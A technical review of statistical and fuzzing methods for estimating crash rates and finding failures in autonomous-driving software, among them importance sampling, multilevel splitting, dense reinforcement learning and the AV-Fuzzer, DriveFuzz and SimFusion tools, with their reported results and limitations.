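To estimate a crash rate from a list of collisions, a tester needs a model of how often each situation arises on the road and a record of how much more often the search produced it. Without both, the 200 or so failures that Dynasto found in each controller could correspond to one crash in a thousand miles or one in ten million.

### Importance sampling

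Let *x* stand for everything that the test varies in one run, and let P(x) be its probability in ordinary traffic. The indicator C(x) equals 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is then:

p = Σ P(x) × C(x)

Plain random sampling draws *n* runs from P and estimates the crash rate as the share that crash. The standard error of this estimate, relative to the true crash rate p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p, a relative error of *e* therefore requires about 1/(pe²) runs. If the true rate is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires about 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01) = 100 million runs, of which about 100 crash.

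Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, q, which favours crashes. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

The ratio in square brackets is the run's weight. The estimate is the average over all runs, counting each crash as its weight and every other run as zero. If the search makes a situation 100,000 times as common as it is in traffic, a crash in that situation counts as one hundred-thousandth of a crash.

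Suppose the search makes 10% of runs crash, and each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The average is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, which is the true rate. Because the weights are equal, the only uncertainty is in the share of runs that crash. Its relative error is √(0.9/(0.1n)) = √(9/n), which falls to 10% at 900 runs. Plain sampling would need about 110,000 times as many runs for the same error.

In practice the weights differ from run to run, which adds to the error. The ideal q would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as in traffic. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without knowing p, so researchers try to learn an approximation.

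### How a search can miss half the risk

The calculation is valid only if q gives some probability to every crash that can happen in traffic. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from cars that cut in and half from stopped cars hidden behind other vehicles, but the search has learned to produce only cut-ins. In 900 runs it causes 90 crashes, each with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% interval of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The true rate of 10⁻⁶ is far outside that interval, and the error can't be detected from the runs.

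A tester can guard against this by taking half of the runs from ordinary traffic, so that any crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also appear in the test. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repeated tests, but almost every individual test would still be misleading. The chance that 450 ordinary runs include a crash into a hidden stopped car is only about one in 4,400, so nearly every test would still give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a test did include such a crash, the crash would have a weight of 2, and the estimate would jump to about 2/900, more than 2,000 times the true rate.

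### Learning from weaker versions of the same driver

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks that had learned to drive in a car-racing simulator. The car was alone on the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The test varied only the shape of the track, which was described by twelve numbers. Across five trained networks, the failure rate ranged from one in 200 runs to one in 2,700, with a median of one in 1,000.

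A reliable driver crashes too rarely to show which tracks are dangerous, but earlier versions of it crashed more often. The team therefore trained a second network, a failure predictor, on the last 150,000 runs from the driver's training. The predictor takes in the track, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the driver's actions, and outputs the probability of a crash. Training it took about five minutes and needed no new driving.

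To find a crash, the team drew 1,000 random tracks, ran the car on the one with the highest predicted chance of a crash, f, and repeated this until the car hit a wall. To estimate the crash rate, they drew random tracks, kept each one with a probability of √f, and weighted each crash in proportion to 1/√f. A track with an f of 25% has a one in two chance of being kept, and one with an f of 0.01% has a one in 100 chance, so a crash on the second track counts 50 times as much.

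The square root is the best choice when the same track can end in a crash on one run and not on the next. Only the relative predictions matter, so if the predictor overestimated the danger of every track by a factor of two, the error would cancel out.

The team repeated the experiment with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, counting a fall as a failure. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates have to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

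| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made finding a crash about 200 times more efficient, but estimating the crash rate only about 15 times more efficient. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the ways of crashing, while a search can stop at the first crash. The team checked the estimates against five million random runs. This check was feasible because crashes were fairly common, but it would not be for a car that crashes once in 100 million runs.

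Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough if the final driver's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. The predictor would then give the new failures a low probability, the test would rarely run them, and most estimates would be too low. The researchers did not test this case, but one baseline gives an idea of how much failures change during training. It replayed the exact starting conditions on which earlier versions had failed. For one of the five humanoids, none of those conditions caused a fall any more. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old tracks could have come up in the test, and none of them caused a crash. The predictor still worked because it had learned what difficult starts have in common.

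The paper suggests running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the testing required, but does not help with failures too rare for plain sampling to find. The humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. This helps catch failures from unfamiliar starts, but not from familiar ones that the final version handles badly in a new way.

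### Traffic learned from a California highway

The researchers knew P exactly for the racing track because they had written the track generator. On a road, P has to describe how other people drive. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned P from video of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California.

The researchers trained one neural network to drive and a second to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving, and rewarded the first when the second misclassified its driving as recorded. They trained several driving networks this way and used the differences between them to define a range of driving styles. For each simulated run, they sampled a style from that range, along with positions, headings and speeds for six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of the highway. The system under test drove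 one of the six.

The team scored each run by its shortest time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current motion. They then applied the cross-entropy method, which learns a sampling distribution in rounds:

1. Draw a set of runs, starting from ordinary traffic.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the 1% with the shortest times to collision.
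3. Shift the sampling distribution towards those runs, giving more influence to the ones that are more likely in ordinary traffic.
4. Repeat, then draw a fresh set of runs and weight them to estimate the rate.

The resulting traffic boxed in the car under test, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster than usual.

For a controller that relied mainly on laser sensors, the team estimated a 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ chance per run that the time to collision would fall below 0.14 seconds (standard error 0.9 × 10⁻⁵). Plain sampling with 1.3 million runs gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (standard error 0.3 × 10⁻⁵), which agrees within the errors. These are not rates for all crashes, because the team measured the time from the centre of the car. That makes it shorter for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, so a low threshold picks out many sideswipes and can miss other crashes.

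O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. But for the laser controller, the method used 500,000 runs to learn where to sample and another 100,000 to make the estimate. With all 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had about half the method's standard error at the 0.14-second threshold. The method did better on a second controller, which used camera images as well as laser data. There, it used 20,000 runs to learn where to sample, and its estimate from another 50,000 had a smaller error than plain sampling would have had with all 70,000.

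One estimate for the laser controller may also show the danger of missing failures. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the method gave 1.08 × 10⁻³ and the large plain sample gave 1.33 × 10⁻³. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance or to the learned traffic producing some dangerous situations too rarely.

### openpilot in sun and rain

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), of the company Trustworthy AI, applied the same approach to software already in use on public roads. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, they tested openpilot, a highway driver-assistance system from comma.ai that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. They ran openpilot's camera-based perception, planning and control software in the CARLA simulator, with five other vehicles on about a kilometre of highway. Each run lasted at most ten seconds.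 They varied the weather, the other drivers' behaviour, and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds.

They used multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method starts with a few hundred runs of ordinary traffic, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous runs. It then changes the copies at random, in a way that accounts for how likely each situation is in traffic. The process repeats with a lower time-to-collision threshold each round. The final probability is the product of the shares of runs that pass each threshold, so no single step has to estimate a tiny number. If half of the runs pass each threshold, for example, the probability of passing 13 thresholds is 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,000.

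The team counted a run as a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes both crashes and extremely close calls. About one run in 10,000 failed. A ten-second run at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). The reference for this figure was a plain sample of about 160,000 runs. At that rate, the sample would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference is uncertain by about a quarter.

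For events this rare, splitting alone reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with plain sampling. The team then trained a generative model on the failures and sampled from it, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold. For events more common than about one in a thousand runs, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of direct sunlight or rain with low or high relative speed. In heavy rain, openpilot misjudged where the lane boundaries were. In one of the sunlight failures, glare blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the car ahead. The planner did not account for that uncertainty. It relied on the estimated position, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the other car. Testing either component alone would have missed this failure. The remedy is to make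 the planner more cautious when perception is uncertain.

The simulation behind the rate of one in 1,250 miles left out the radar that most equipped cars had, the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and the driver who might have braked, so the rate does not describe openpilot as people used it. Since every group involved sun or rain, the rate also depends on how often the model included those conditions and how realistically CARLA rendered them.

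### Training traffic on its critical moments

A longer drive gives the other vehicles many more chances to act, and almost none of those chances matter. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses both difficulties. It simulates traffic using driving data collected in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres (31 accelerations and a lane change to either side) with the probabilities found in the data.

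The test changes this traffic only when a situation becomes critical. A neural network then sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a specific dangerous manoeuvre, while all the other vehicles behave as usual. Each step of a run has a ratio, the manoeuvre's ordinary probability divided by its probability in the test, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If ordinary drivers make a certain cut-in one time in 10,000 and the test makes it one time in ten, that step multiplies the weight by 0.001. Steps that the network does not change multiply it by 1. If the network altered every step, small differences would compound. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 150 steps would multiply the weight by about 1.6 million.

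The network also has to learn from very few crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses data from every step, so noise obscures the information from the crashes. The team's "dense" version removes the steps at which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining steps together. In a test where the adversary's only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The dense version learned to cause them, while the ordinary version made no progress.

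To estimate a crash rate, the training reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. This encourages the network to make likely crashes common in the test, which keeps their weights small. But the network can also avoid the penalty by never producing a crash, and when the team let it collect its own training data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The team solved this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

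In the basic simulation, an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic. Applying the weights reduced this to 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per run, or one in about 1.6 million miles, which matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The ordinary simulation took 234 million runs but would have produced only about 37 crashes at that rate, so the match confirms the method's overall crash rate to within about 30%. The comparison by type of crash is less precise.

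The team calculated how many runs each kind of traffic needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
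| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These counts leave out the driving needed to train the traffic. However, the team tested a second automated car without retraining the traffic, and the estimate was still accurate and took about a thousandth of the runs.

### A real car among virtual ones

The last two rows come from a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The tracks were empty, and a simulator generated the surrounding traffic. It sent the simulated vehicles' positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and received the car's actual movements in return. This tested a real car's planning, steering and braking without putting anyone at risk, but not whether the car could detect other vehicles with its cameras and lasers.

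The reductions of more than 100,000 times on the track are not comparable with those in simulation, because the track tests used a different traffic model, which gives a different crash rate. Feng and colleagues expected their full traffic model to need about 10,000 laps even with trained traffic, too many for a university group, so they used simpler formulas for how cars follow each other and change lanes. The track tests show that the method can run with a real car, but they do not validate the crash rate, because nobody drove the 25 million laps needed to check it.

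### The rate depends on the traffic model

All four studies check their estimates against plain sampling from the same simulator. This can reveal errors in the search, but not in the model of how people drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true rate of cut-in crashes is twice the estimate. If a crash requires three independent mistakes and the model makes each half as common as it should be, the estimate is one-eighth of the true rate. More runs narrow the confidence interval but don't correct these errors. As an extreme example, Feng and colleagues had to replace the driver models in SUMO, the traffic simulator they adapted, because its default drivers are designed never to crash.

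The simpler models used on the test tracks are modified versions of two standard formulas, one of which is the Intelligent Driver Model from the pedestrian tests. Rahmani and colleagues say that such formulas reproduce the overall behaviour of traffic but struggle with the variation between individual drivers. Crash rates depend heavily on that variation, because the most careless drivers cause a disproportionate share of the danger. Learned models fit individual behaviour better. O'Kelly and colleagues say that earlier researchers had checked the kind of model used in their study against the highway recordings, comparing speeds, accelerations, lane changes, hard braking and collision rates. But they also note that recordings of human traffic do not show how people behave around automated cars.

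Road data can neither confirm nor refute the openpilot estimate of one failure in 1,250 miles. The software had driven more than 10 million miles when Norden and colleagues wrote. At the estimated rate, it would have had about 8,000 crashes or extremely close calls, yet they mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The estimate and the lack of reports are compatible if drivers and radar prevented most of the failures and nobody reported the close calls.

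Papers from 2024 to 2026 mostly focus on the simulated traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic to the particular vehicle under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a "Driving Intelligence Test" that estimates crash rates with the same combination of naturalistic and adversarial traffic. The paper notes that realistic simulated driving may still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate, because the training data contains so few of them.

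One method gives simulated drivers a set of human errors, each with its own probability. Studies of crash causes indicate how much each error contributes to each type of crash, and an optimiser picks the probabilities that bring the simulated frequency of each crash type closest to the recorded one. The calculation assumes that crashes rise in direct proportion to each error's probability. This assumption fails for crashes that require two errors at once, because doubling both probabilities would quadruple the number of those crashes. An independent test of the model would also need crash records from other roads or years, since the probabilities were chosen to match the records used for tuning.

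Other researchers use crash records to generate dangerous traffic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) raised the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) looks up real crashes relevant to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. Crash records can make the failures more realistic, but these collision shares, like the find rates for ACAS X, don't measure how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic.

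Norden and colleagues accept that a wrong traffic model biases the estimated crash rate, but argue that the search still finds dangerous situations efficiently. That is a good argument for using these methods in development, but a flawed model may still rank the safety of two software versions incorrectly. Suppose version A has 6 cut-in crashes and 2 rear-end crashes per 10 million simulated runs, and version B has 3 and 6. Version A looks safer, with 8 crashes against 9. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the totals become 14 and 12, and version B is safer.

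Importance sampling makes this kind of error easy to investigate. The traffic model enters the estimate only through P(x) in the weights, so a tester can replace it with another plausible model and recalculate the crash rate from the same runs, as long as those runs cover the situations the new model makes common. If doubling the frequency of cut-ins changes the crash rate by 5%, a rough estimate of that frequency is good enough, but if the crash rate nearly doubles, the tester needs better data on cut-ins before relying on the result.

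## Searches on complete driving software

Most driving controllers in the studies described so far were formulas or small neural networks that received exact positions. Baidu Apollo and Autoware are open-source stacks that process camera and laser data, plan the car's path, and control steering and braking. Both have driven cars on public roads. The CARLA simulator can also run learned drivers, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into a planned path. Researchers usually test such software by fuzzing, running a program on many altered inputs and watching for errors. Here the inputs are traffic situations, and each new batch builds on the ones that came closest to a crash.

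### How a complete stack changes the test

Runs are slow because the simulator has to produce camera images and laser returns, and the driving software has to process them. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) needed about 30 seconds per run for a pedestrian scenario in CARLA and more than five minutes for a highway scenario in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The 4,000 runs that Dynasto used on its two-lane highway would take 33 hours at the CARLA speed and 15 days at the BeamNG.tech speed.

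A search also cannot access much of a driving stack's state. The aircraft searches could return to any moment by replaying a list of seeds, but a driving stack runs many programs at once that exchange messages, so small differences in timing can change what the car does. In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) make the driving software follow the simulator's clock, because the software would otherwise lack fresh sensor data whenever the simulator fell behind real time. They also found that code coverage, the share of a program's code that has run, is of little use here, although it is a standard guide for fuzzing. A driving stack constantly repeats the same loops, so coverage soon stops rising, whatever the traffic does.

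A crash can start in any part of the driving software. Kim and colleagues describe a perception fault that slightly misjudges the distance to an object. The error looks harmless when engineers test perception alone, but the planner then uses the wrong distance. In another case, a wrong control command moves the car into a position where perception fails. The fault may also lie in the simulator, as it did for three of the bugs they found.

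### The AV-Fuzzer loop

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, which supplied it with images from two cameras and data from one laser scanner. Their search varies only what the other vehicles do:

1. **Encode.** The tester picks a road, the other vehicles and their starting positions. A scenario is then a sequence of manoeuvres for each vehicle, such as speeding up to 25 metres per second and then changing lane. Target speeds range from 0 to 41 metres per second.
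2. **Simulate.** The program creates a first set of scenarios with random manoeuvres, and Apollo drives through each one.
3. **Score.** During each run the program computes a "safety potential", the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs for a comfortable stop.
4. **Recombine and mutate.** A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios with the lowest safety potential. It swaps parts between pairs of them and changes single manoeuvres at random, then simulates the results.
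5. **Search nearby.** When a scenario comes close to a crash, the program pauses the genetic algorithm and spends a set time on close variants of that scenario.
6. **Restart.** If the scores stop improving, the program generates a large number of random scenarios and starts again from those least like anything it has tried.

Suppose Apollo is driving at 20 metres per second and brakes comfortably at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If an overtaking car leaves it 60 metres of clear road, the safety potential is 10 metres. If the same car slows down after moving in and leaves only 45 metres, the potential falls to −5 metres. The search keeps the second run and alters it further. In one of the violations that Li and colleagues found, an overtaking car similarly leaves little space in front of Apollo.

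AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios in which Apollo crashed, while random fuzzing found one and AST found five in the same time. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 into five types, two of which resemble accidents that companies had reported to California's motor vehicle department. AV-Fuzzer found all five types within 20 hours, but the other methods found at most two in 200 hours.

The comparison with AST is weaker evidence for AV-Fuzzer than the comparison with random search, because AST looks only for the most likely failure, while AV-Fuzzer restarts its search to find a variety of failures. Random search found one crash and AV-Fuzzer found 13, which shows that the score and the recombination help find crashes in a complete stack, where a tester can do only a few thousand runs.

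### More ways to disturb the car and more ways to fail

DriveFuzz runs in CARLA and starts from a route between two points on a map. In each cycle, it adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch. It tries several variants of that addition and of the weather, keeps the combination that gave the worst driving, and builds on it in the next cycle. The failures it looks for are collisions, speeding, leaving the lane, running a red light and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a reason.

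To compare runs without a violation, it uses a driving quality score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Here *d* is the smallest distance to another road user and *c* is a weight that the tester sets. The program counts the first five terms in simulation frames. If *c* is 1 and the simulator runs at 20 frames a second, one second of braking at 0.6 *g* lowers the score by 20, while passing a pedestrian at half a metre lowers it by 2. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian can therefore score lower than one that drives past without reacting. The score leads the search towards emergencies, whether or not they involve a driving error.

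Kim and colleagues tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA. They reported 34 bugs, of which 33 were new, with 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself. When they published, the developers had confirmed 10 of the 34 and were still reviewing the others. The safer figure is 10, because confirmation by the developers is good evidence that a fault is real.

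The search limits other vehicles to a speed such as 20 miles an hour and pedestrians to 6, and no pedestrian can stand still and then jump out. These limits remove many unavoidable crashes, but they also remove fast traffic, so the results provide little evidence about highway driving.

Other searches look for violations of traffic law. In *LawBreaker*, Sun wrote China's traffic laws in a formal language and searched for ways to make Apollo break them. The search found 14 kinds of violation, and 173 of its tests caused accidents. *VioHawk* (2024) turns each law into areas of the map that are forbidden at a given moment, such as an intersection while the light is red, and alters the traffic to try to make the car enter them. On a benchmark of 42 known violations by Apollo, it reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many as earlier tools. Comparing tools on a shared set of known failures is fairer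 than comparing the number each one reports, because every tool has the same targets.

### Near misses in crash-free runs

Most fuzzers alter a scenario at its start and simulate it to the end. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that reuses runs that ended safely. Foresee searches the recorded positions and speeds for moments when another road user crossed the car's path or would have come within 2 metres of it after a small change in the car's speed or heading. It ranks these moments by risk, cuts out a few seconds around the riskiest, and simulates four variants of each clip in which the nearest vehicle has a different steering angle or is a different model.

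The researchers tested two learned drivers, InterFuser and TransFuser, on 120 routes in CARLA, and used only the routes that each driver had completed without an infraction. The table gives the results for ten-second clips and up to four near misses per route, averaged over three repeats. The second method compared is an earlier predictor that flags unfamiliar camera images.

| | InterFuser | TransFuser |
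|---|---|---|
| Routes without an infraction | 103 | 111 |
| Near misses tested | 274 | 179 |
| Collisions, Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Collisions, camera-based predictor | 65 | 23 |
| Collisions, random moments | 33 | 21 |

Naziri and Stocco report a failure rate of 34% for InterFuser, calculated as collisions divided by near misses. Each near miss had four variants, so about one run in 12 crashed for InterFuser and about one in 25 for TransFuser. Foresee's advantage is clear for InterFuser but small for TransFuser, where choosing moments at random did almost as well.

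A fuller search, run to see what Foresee missed, used clips cut around every second of the InterFuser runs. It took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, or 40% of the collisions in about a tenth of the time. The true share may be higher, because neighbouring clips overlap and the fuller search can count one dangerous moment as several collisions.

Foresee also found crashes on routes where DriveFuzz had found no failure. Over two rounds, DriveFuzz found 33 failures for InterFuser and Foresee added 31. For TransFuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee added 17.

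The clips do not exactly continue the original runs, because Foresee saves each vehicle's position, direction and model but not its speed or the driver's internal memory. A crash in a clip therefore shows that the driver can fail in a situation like the near miss, but a tester would still have to show that a full drive can lead to that situation. The changes can also be large, although Naziri and Stocco call them minimal. The new steering angle can be anything from full left to full right.

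### What goes wrong

**Vehicles that cut in or encroach.** This problem recurs most widely, appearing in the Apollo crashes of 2020 and again in Apollo 8, where Naziri and Stocco traced it through the stack. When another vehicle edges into Apollo's lane, the planner produces a sharp avoidance path. The control software overcorrects, and the car wobbles more and more until it leaves its lane and hits a wall, pole or bench, which perception does not always detect in time. The trace suggests that the failure lies in planning and control, with perception contributing at the end. It gives no sign that Apollo mispredicted the other vehicle's path.

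Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, also has trouble with cut-ins. In Sorokin and colleagues' search, a slower car cut in front of it, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 40% of the CARLA runs. Like the earlier find rates, this 40% is not a failure rate.

**Late braking.** *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned drivers in BeamNG.tech and recorded what each network did frame by frame. In two cases, the network had the visual information it needed but was slow to act on it. In the first, a vehicle approached on the wrong side of the road. The network kept the throttle slightly open and steered almost straight, then braked fully in the last frame shown, when it was too late. In the second, a vehicle turned across the car's path. The network kept the throttle at or near its maximum, never applied more than 4% braking, and swerved at the last moment.

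*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searches for weaknesses in Apollo's perception and then checks how they affect the rest of the stack. Some of these weaknesses led to critical failures. The openpilot crash in strong sunlight followed the same pattern, since the perception module output its uncertainty but the planner did not account for it. Faults that pass from one module to another have been found in Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, which is the best argument for testing the whole stack in closed loop.

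Foresee found 30 failures in 144 tests of Apollo 8. Naziri and Stocco describe all of them as collisions, but five were deadlocks, in which the car got stuck. A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one, except in the middle of an intersection.

**Side collisions and lane changes.** Across four further CARLA maps, 181 of the 291 collisions that Foresee found with InterFuser and TransFuser were side impacts. Many of these may have happened because the nearest vehicle turned into the car, rather than because the car changed lanes unsafely, since half of Foresee's method is to give that vehicle a random steering angle. Foresee has no rule for deciding who was at fault. When Naziri and Stocco introduced bad weather and changed nothing else, 34 of 46 collisions were still side impacts, so the driving systems' own behaviour probably explains some of them.

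### Crashes that depend on the simulator

Sorokin and colleagues measured how often a detailed simulator and a simple one produce the same verdict. The simple simulator gives the driving software exact positions and moves the vehicles by basic formulas. The team used one pair of simulators to run Autoware Mini and another to run FrenetiX, a motion planner that researchers use in a test van at the Technical University of Munich. They ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

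These figures are high only because most scenarios were safe in both simulators. Across all scenarios, 1.7% failed in both and 21.5% to 37.7% failed in only one. So only about 4% to 7% of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator failed in both.

SimFusion uses this pattern to save time. It trains a classifier on the paired runs to predict whether the simulators will agree on a new scenario. During the search, a genetic algorithm generates scenarios, and SimFusion runs each one in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with more than 80% confidence. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one.

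The comparison included a search that skips the simulation when a surrogate model's prediction is clear enough. The table gives the number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, averaged over six searches.

| Search | Pedestrian crossing, Autoware Mini | Cut-in, Autoware Mini | Highway, FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
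| Surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion found about twice as many failures as a search using only the detailed simulator in the same time, and ran the detailed simulator 31% less often. It found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random, so most of the improvement came from mixing the two simulators and a smaller part from the classifier. Searches using only the simple simulator each ran more than 600 cut-in scenarios, but none produced a failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator, so testing only in a fast simulator can be misleading.

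The method that makes this saving also misses some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

These figures treat the detailed simulator, CARLA, as correct, but DriveFuzz found three bugs in it. In the pedestrian scenario, CARLA also advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second moves 1.5 metres. The distance limit for a failure was 1 metre, so a close result can depend on where the steps fall. A crash is more credible if it also occurs in a second detailed simulator, and most credible if it occurs on a test track.

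### Runs that do not repeat

The same scenario can end differently when it is run again, because timing varies and some drivers contain random elements. Naziri and Stocco account for this by running every experiment three times and averaging the results, but they do not report how many individual tests changed from safe to crash.

Sorokin and colleagues ran the CARLA-only search on the pedestrian scenario six times, and each run found between 32 and 150 failures. Much of that spread comes from the genetic algorithm's random choices, so a comparison of two tools based on one search each could easily rank the worse tool higher.

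Testers can rerun each reported crash and publish the share of reruns that crash again. If a crash occurs in 30% of reruns, five runs have an 83% chance of showing it at least once. An irregular crash is still a real failure, since a car on the road will also meet the same situation with slightly different timing. DriveFuzz records every message passed between the programs, so developers can replay the data and see which module failed. But checking that a repair prevents the crash requires a new closed-loop run.

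### Duplicate failures

A search that works by altering its best results tends to find the same failure many times. In the studies above, 13 crashes of Apollo fell into 5 types, and 173 accidents into 14 kinds of law violation. One search found 247 failures in the pedestrian scenario in SimFusion, but these can't be 247 separate faults, because the scenario has only three settings: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk.

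Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures by how the runs developed, for example the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures fell into 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But they were less evenly spread across the groups, with an evenness score of 43% against 80%, so a large share of the extra failures were repeats of common types. The researchers formed the groups from all the methods' failures, which favours whichever method contributed the most.

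*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) presents AutoFuzz, a tool that addresses duplicates during the search. AutoFuzz learns from earlier runs which starting scenarios are unlikely to lead to a new kind of violation, and drops them before simulating them. The tester still has to define what counts as new. Grouping violations by cause would be the most useful to a developer, because one repair would then remove a whole group, but somebody has to diagnose each violation first.

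### Software versions

| Study | Driving software | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Apollo | LGSVL |
| Sun, 2022 | Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 | LGSVL |
| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | Autoware, Behavior Agent | CARLA |
| Naziri and Stocco, 2025 | InterFuser, TransFuser, Apollo 8 | CARLA 0.9.10.1 |
| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | Autoware Mini, FrenetiX | CARLA and BeamNG.tech, each with a simple simulator |
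| Do and colleagues, 2026 | Four learned drivers, from 2016 to 2026 | BeamNG.tech |

Research lags behind the software it tests. Li and colleagues noted in 2020 that Baidu updated Apollo every week, yet *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still uses Apollo 7.0. This is partly because connecting a driving stack to a simulator takes work. *ADFuzz*, the published code for AutoFuzz, comes with instructions for particular pairs of stack and simulator, such as openpilot with CARLA 0.9.11.

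A failure found in one version of driving software may be fixed in a later one. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) reports that developers confirmed all the flaws it found in Apollo and fixed them in version 6. But newer versions are not always safer. *LawBreaker* (2022) reports that Apollo 6.0 broke more traffic laws than 5.0 because it drove more aggressively.

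Developers can rerun every old failing scenario on each new release as a regression test, but finding new faults requires a new search. With AV-Fuzzer, that search takes 20 hours, which would fit into a weekly release cycle.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can repair a rule in Apollo's planner by hand. A learned driving model has no single line of code to correct, but developers can fine-tune it on the failures that a search finds. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing* reports that a learned driving model produced fewer violations after this fine-tuning.

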